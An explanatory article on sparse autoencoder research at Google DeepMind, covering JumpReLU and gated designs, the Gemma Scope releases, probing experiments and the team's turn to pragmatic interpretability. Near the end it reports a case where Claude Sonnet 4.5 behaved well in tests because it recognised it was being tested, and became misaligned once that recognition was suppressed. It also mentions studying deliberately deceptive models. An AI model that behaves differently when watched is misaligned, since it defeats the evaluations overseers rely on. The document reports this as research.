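They trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty removed most high-frequency latents and barely changed the distribution of the others. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the plain L0 penalty at the same L0, but still better than with gated or TopK SAEs. High-frequency latents therefore explain only a small part of JumpReLU's lead at this site, and gated SAEs were not at the limit. The evidence covers one layer of one model, so the conjecture could still hold elsewhere.

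The interpretability results were less favourable to JumpReLU. Smith and colleagues argued that the usual score, an average over all latents, is misleading because it gives a latent that is active on half of all tokens no more weight than one that is almost never active. An SAE could score very well, they argued, if most of its latents each detected one pair of adjacent tokens, even if a few dense, uninterpretable latents did all the reconstruction. They therefore also weighted each latent's score by how often the latent is active.

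On the weighted score, JumpReLU SAEs with the frequency penalty tended to do better than standard ones, but gated SAEs appeared to be the best design at low L0, where SAEs are supposed to be easiest to interpret. The unweighted score showed no clear pattern, with gated and TopK SAEs slightly ahead. At high L0, the JumpReLU SAEs became more interpretable as L0 rose, which Smith and colleagues could not explain.

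The team was unsure whether the new penalty was an improvement overall, because it might simply split one uninterpretable latent into several less frequent ones that are just as uninterpretable. They noted that gated SAEs might do the same. High-frequency latents might also represent something real that nobody yet understands. A commenter on the post suggested that some could be directions in a subspace the model uses all the time, in which case breaking them up would make the SAE less accurate while raising its score. A team member replied that something like this was "pretty plausible" and that they would probably have checked further if they were continuing with SAEs. The post also announced that the team was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority.

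### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

By then JumpReLU was already the team's standard design. On 31 July 2024, within weeks of *Jumping Ahead*, the team released Gemma Scope, a free collection of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Lieberum and colleagues said they chose the design because it was "a slight Pareto improvement" over the alternatives and because the number of active latents could vary between tokens.

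Gemma Scope covers every layer of the 2B and 9B models, at all three sites, and a few layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. Counting versions at different sparsity levels, there are more than 2,000 SAEs. Training them took over 20% of the compute used for GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Google DeepMind released them because few outside groups had the resources to train their own.

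The team kept using JumpReLU after its priorities changed. On 19 December 2025 it released a larger collection for the Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as for the first collection, and over 1 trillion trained parameters in total.

The new collection has SAEs for every layer of all five sizes, in both base and chat versions. It also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input, and some models that span several layers. These help researchers trace a computation from one layer to the next.

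The technical paper, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, keeps the JumpReLU function, the straight-through estimator and even the window width of 0.001, but changes the loss in three ways:

- The sparsity penalty now depends on the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target, so the researcher can choose L0 in advance, as with TopK. *Jumping Ahead* had already tried a version of this and found that it did not harm the trade-off.
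- An additional penalty targets high-frequency latents. In its aggressive form it eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens.
- A Matryoshka loss, named after the nested Russian dolls, requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by itself, then a larger part that includes the first, and so on up to the whole.

The Matryoshka loss addresses feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate when a more specific latent already covers the case. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because the latent for "snake" already includes that information. Matryoshka training requires the early latents to reconstruct the input without the later, more specific ones, which encourages them to cover every case of the general concept. Google DeepMind said the technique resolved certain flaws in the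 first Gemma Scope.

For the chat models, McDougall and colleagues further trained the base models' SAEs on the chat models' own responses. They cited the 2024 result as their reason for using JumpReLU and did not run a new comparison with gated or TopK SAEs. Their list of open problems includes debugging strange behaviour and tracing large computations, but they wrote that they were "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures".

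## The March 2025 decision to deprioritise sparse autoencoder research

The gated and JumpReLU papers measured progress by the sparsity-fidelity trade-off, with ratings of the latents as a safeguard. A better trade-off does not show what an SAE is useful for, so Smith and colleagues compared SAEs with a much simpler method on a practical task, and the simpler method did better. They published the result in March 2025 and announced that the team was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority.

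### The idea behind the test

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so Smith and colleagues couldn't check an SAE's dictionary directly and looked for indirect evidence. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever to help with ambitious goals, such as telling whether a model is only pretending to be well behaved, they should already make it possible to do something that is hard to do without them. The team wanted a task that people outside interpretability care about, with a measurable result and a strong existing method to compare against. They would also have been encouraged if the SAE had come close to that method's result by a clearly different route.

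They chose probing. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations with labelled examples. It computes

score = w · x + b

where *x* is the activation, and training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that examples with the property score high. This probe is dense, because it can put weight on all 3,584 numbers in a residual-stream activation of Gemma 2 9B. A sparse SAE probe is the same kind of classifier, but it sees only the activations of a few chosen latents.

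The dense probe is trained directly on the labels, which are not used to train the SAE, so the team expected the probe to do better on data like its training data. They were more interested in out-of-distribution data, which comes from other sources. Any training set contains accidental patterns. If all the harmful prompts happened to be short, a probe could do well by measuring length and then fail on long harmful prompts. A dense probe has thousands of weights that can pick up such patterns. If latents match the model's real concepts, a probe on a few of them should depend on the relevant concepts and little else, so it should generalise better.

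### Detecting harmful intent

The probes had to detect whether a user was asking the chat version of Gemma 2 9B for help in doing harm, whether or not the model complied. The team used 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples, with harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. A further 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and included harmless prompts that look harmful. All the probes read the residual stream at layer 20, where probing worked most reliably.

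The metric was AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The dense probe achieved 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on out-of-distribution data.

The SAE probes did worse, and in the opposite pattern to the one the team had predicted. Even the best single latent could not fit the training set. Probes using about 20 latents could, and they were also nearly perfect on the validation data, but they transferred distinctly worse to the out-of-distribution data. The results were similar whether the team picked the latents whose average activation differed most between harmful and harmless prompts or selected them using a regression with an L1 penalty.

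The team first suspected that the SAEs, which came from Gemma Scope, were at a disadvantage because their training data had contained no replies written by the chat model. Training new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuning the old ones on it helped by similar amounts, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

The team also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This probe has as many weights as the original one, so a shortage of latents cannot limit its performance. It scored less than 0.003 below the original probe on data like the training data. Out of distribution, the gap was 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones. The SAEs had therefore discarded some of the model's information about harmful intent.

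Smith and colleagues listed several other possible causes. Perhaps no short combination of concepts matches what the people who compiled the datasets counted as harmful. The SAEs might have learned the right concepts in distorted form, or missed some of them. Or the dictionary might represent accidental patterns just as well as the real signal, in which case a sparse probe would not favour the signal. The team guessed that several of these causes applied. Better training might fix distorted or missing concepts, but it would not help if harmful intent has no simple description in terms of the model's concepts.

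### Finding flaws in the data

The team's data contained accidental patterns. In an early run, one of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. The team found that only Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting questions. The team also found differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them before the final comparison.

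This was the project's one success for SAEs, but it made the dense probe harder for them to beat in the final comparison, because the probe was trained on the cleaned data. Without the cleaning, the probe would presumably have learned the same accidental patterns and generalised worse.

SAEs may not be necessary for this kind of check. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used an SAE latent to find that the AI-written texts in one dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human ones. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most to punctuation, which could have led them to the same conclusion. SAEs still have some advantage because separate latents can reveal several patterns, while an ordinary probe has one direction and reveals only the strongest.

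### Why the team changed its priorities

Smith and colleagues called the probing results "disheartening" but said they were not enough on their own to change course. Kantamneni and colleagues, who included Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had meanwhile run a much broader test with Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs. They assembled 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and asked whether adding SAE probes to five standard kinds of classifier would improve results. For each task they chose the method with the best validation score, once from the standard classifiers alone and once with SAE probes included, and compared the two choices on new data.

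With plenty of training data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes did not raise the average score when examples were scarce or when one class was much rarer than the other. A direct comparison on data with wrong labels also showed no benefit. On eight tasks with altered test data, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. On one, a latent that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase.

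Other groups had reported poor results using SAEs for unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model) and steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations). The few successes with a clear comparison to simpler methods seemed to the team to come mostly from narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions. SAEs also had known defects: feature absorption, small activations that often made no sense, and latents that could fail to respond to text matching their descriptions.

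The team based its argument on these results taken together. Any one task might suit SAEs badly, but if SAEs were a big step forward, "it should not be so hard" to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on researchers having tried the right tasks, and Smith and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew which tasks those were.

The team thought the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs, but did not think SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. It would keep using SAEs, particularly to explore unexplained behaviour, and could imagine returning to the research if someone made progress on the core defects. It admitted that it could not reliably tell the fundamental defects from the fixable ones. For the time being, it would study how training changes a model, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that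 reason at length before answering.

### How the architecture work figured

Rajamanoharan, first author on both architecture papers, was joint lead author of the March 2025 post with Lewis Smith. The team recommended that future work do much less "hill-climbing on sparsity reconstruction trade-offs" and more to understand and fix the problems that make SAEs disappointing in use. The quoted phrase fairly describes the work in the gated and JumpReLU papers. The team did not object to new designs as such, and it praised the Matryoshka SAE for its progress on feature absorption.

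The team was not choosing between the gated design and JumpReLU when it made this decision. It used JumpReLU SAEs in the harmful-intent experiment and reported no results for gated ones on that task. It compared the two designs only in the separate experiment on high-frequency latents, where it measured reconstruction and interpretability.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs on probing. The designs were published between October 2023 and December 2024 and included the original ReLU, gated, TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. All the SAEs had about 16,000 latents and came from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probes on 16 latents did slightly better with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the spread in the data. Newer designs could still help a little, but more than a year of improvements in reconstruction had not clearly made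 SAEs better for probing.

Results for steering are similar. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. To steer a model, they added one latent's decoder direction to its activations. A second language model graded the output on whether it contained the latent's concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The combined score runs from 0 to 2. The table gives averages for three of the designs, before and after Wang and colleagues selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token.

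| Language model | ReLU | Gated | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, before selection | 0.142 | 0.117 | 0.131 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, before selection | 0.183 | 0.132 | 0.155 |
| Gemma 2 9B, before selection | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.113 |
| Gemma 2 2B, after selection | 0.280 | 0.303 | 0.238 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, after selection | 0.364 | 0.395 | 0.448 |
| Gemma 2 9B, after selection | 0.393 | 0.143 | 0.258 |

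Before selection, the plain ReLU design steered slightly better than both of Google DeepMind's designs in all three models. After selection, each of the three designs came first in one model. The differences before selection are tiny on a scale that goes up to 2, so they are weak evidence that ReLU SAEs are better. But there is no sign that correcting shrinkage helped. It would not be expected to help much here, because steering uses only a latent's direction and the researcher tunes the strength separately, so the accuracy of the encoder's activations matters little.

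Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether more interpretable SAEs steer better. Across all 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.30, where 1 would mean that both scores rank the SAEs identically. After selection it was 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Before selection, the correlation was 0.42 among JumpReLU SAEs and −0.20 among gated ones, but with only 18 SAEs per design, the gated figure is also compatible with zero.

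### Does sparse probing test the SAE?

Marks, who had questioned the gated SAE's auxiliary term in 2024, now questioned what the harmful-intent experiment could show. Nanda had argued on X that a complete and crisp decomposition into interpretable concepts should have done better on the task. Marks disagreed, arguing that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable latents, sparse probes on those latents might not generalise much better than dense ones. Marks thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, which is not fundamentally a claim about SAEs. Marks therefore saw the failure as a limit of interpretability in general, in a setting where there had been no strong reason to expect it to help.

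Smith and colleagues had partly conceded the point in the post, writing that they were now much less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat linear probes out of distribution. Nanda replied to Marks that the probing result was only one of several reasons for the decision, and that team members disagreed about how much it should count. He still considered it evidence against SAEs, because detecting harmful intent matters in practice. He would have accepted a slightly worse score, but thought a clear gap implied that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because they were poor SAEs or because the model has no concept of harmful intent.

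Marks accepted much of this, including that poor reconstruction and blurry latents are problems with SAEs, but drew a different conclusion from cases where linear probes beat SAEs. A linear probe used purely as a classifier explains nothing about the model, so Marks argued that these results should make people less optimistic about interpretability as a whole. Conmy, a co-author of both architecture papers, reported having already become less optimistic, and replied that SAEs were still underperforming relative to the field's investment.

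The objection is valid for the comparison of sparse and dense probes, but it does not apply to the probes trained on reconstructions. A perfect SAE would reproduce each activation exactly, so a dense probe would perform equally well on the reconstructions. The out-of-distribution loss of about 0.04 to 0.05 is therefore a shortcoming of these particular SAEs.

Marks thought it would be fairer to let a person read the latents and decide which ones the classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar with a language model. On three tasks where SAE probes generalised badly, they had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight latents by relevance, using written descriptions. On two of the tasks, keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUROC on altered data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the alteration had lowered it.

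### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the Google DeepMind team gave up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. It planned to work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, use the simplest method that works, and measure progress on "proxy tasks", which are objective tasks on current models that stand in for goals researchers cannot yet test. For example, researchers can plant a hidden aim in a current model and try to find it, as a proxy for finding hidden aims in future models.

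The team's 2024 work on SAEs was a central example of what it wanted to avoid. The team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed much faster if it had used proxy tasks instead of trade-off curves. A perfect reconstruction would be very valuable, but nobody knew what a somewhat smaller reconstruction error implied about what an SAE could do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the same month, Nanda (2025) said of the first half of 2024, when the team introduced the gated SAE, "I honestly don't think I learned that much".

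The team still considered SAEs good at suggesting hypotheses about unexplained behaviour. Researchers had used them to find, for example, that models represent whether they know facts about a given person or thing. Nanda said that SAEs perform worse than linear probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. One case from Anthropic impressed the team. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in tests because it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers computed a direction from one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind, SAEs did not beat this simple method.

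### Comparisons with random SAEs

In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, challenged the usual measures of SAE quality more directly. They asked how well an SAE scores when training is barely able to teach it anything about directions. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder's. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

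These tests covered ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs, with TopK SAEs in an appendix, but not gated ones. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the number of active latents per batch instead of per token. The table gives results for JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. The editing score measures how well one can change a single fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

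| JumpReLU SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy, one latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.704 | 0.722 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.789 | 0.672 | 0.739 |
| Random decoder | 0.578 | 0.694 | 0.551 |
| Random encoder | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.623 |

The soft-frozen SAE comes closest to the trained SAE overall, but it is less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can still change these latents a good deal. The versions with a fully random decoder or encoder reconstruct much worse than the trained SAE. The random decoder's probing accuracy is harder to dismiss, because it almost equals that of the trained SAE. Korznikov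 and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance. At layer 19 the trained JumpReLU SAE led more clearly, with an accuracy of 0.813 against 0.736 for the best alternative.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some common and some very rare. JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. TopK recovered 43%, but it did not have the same advantage on real language models. They described their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".
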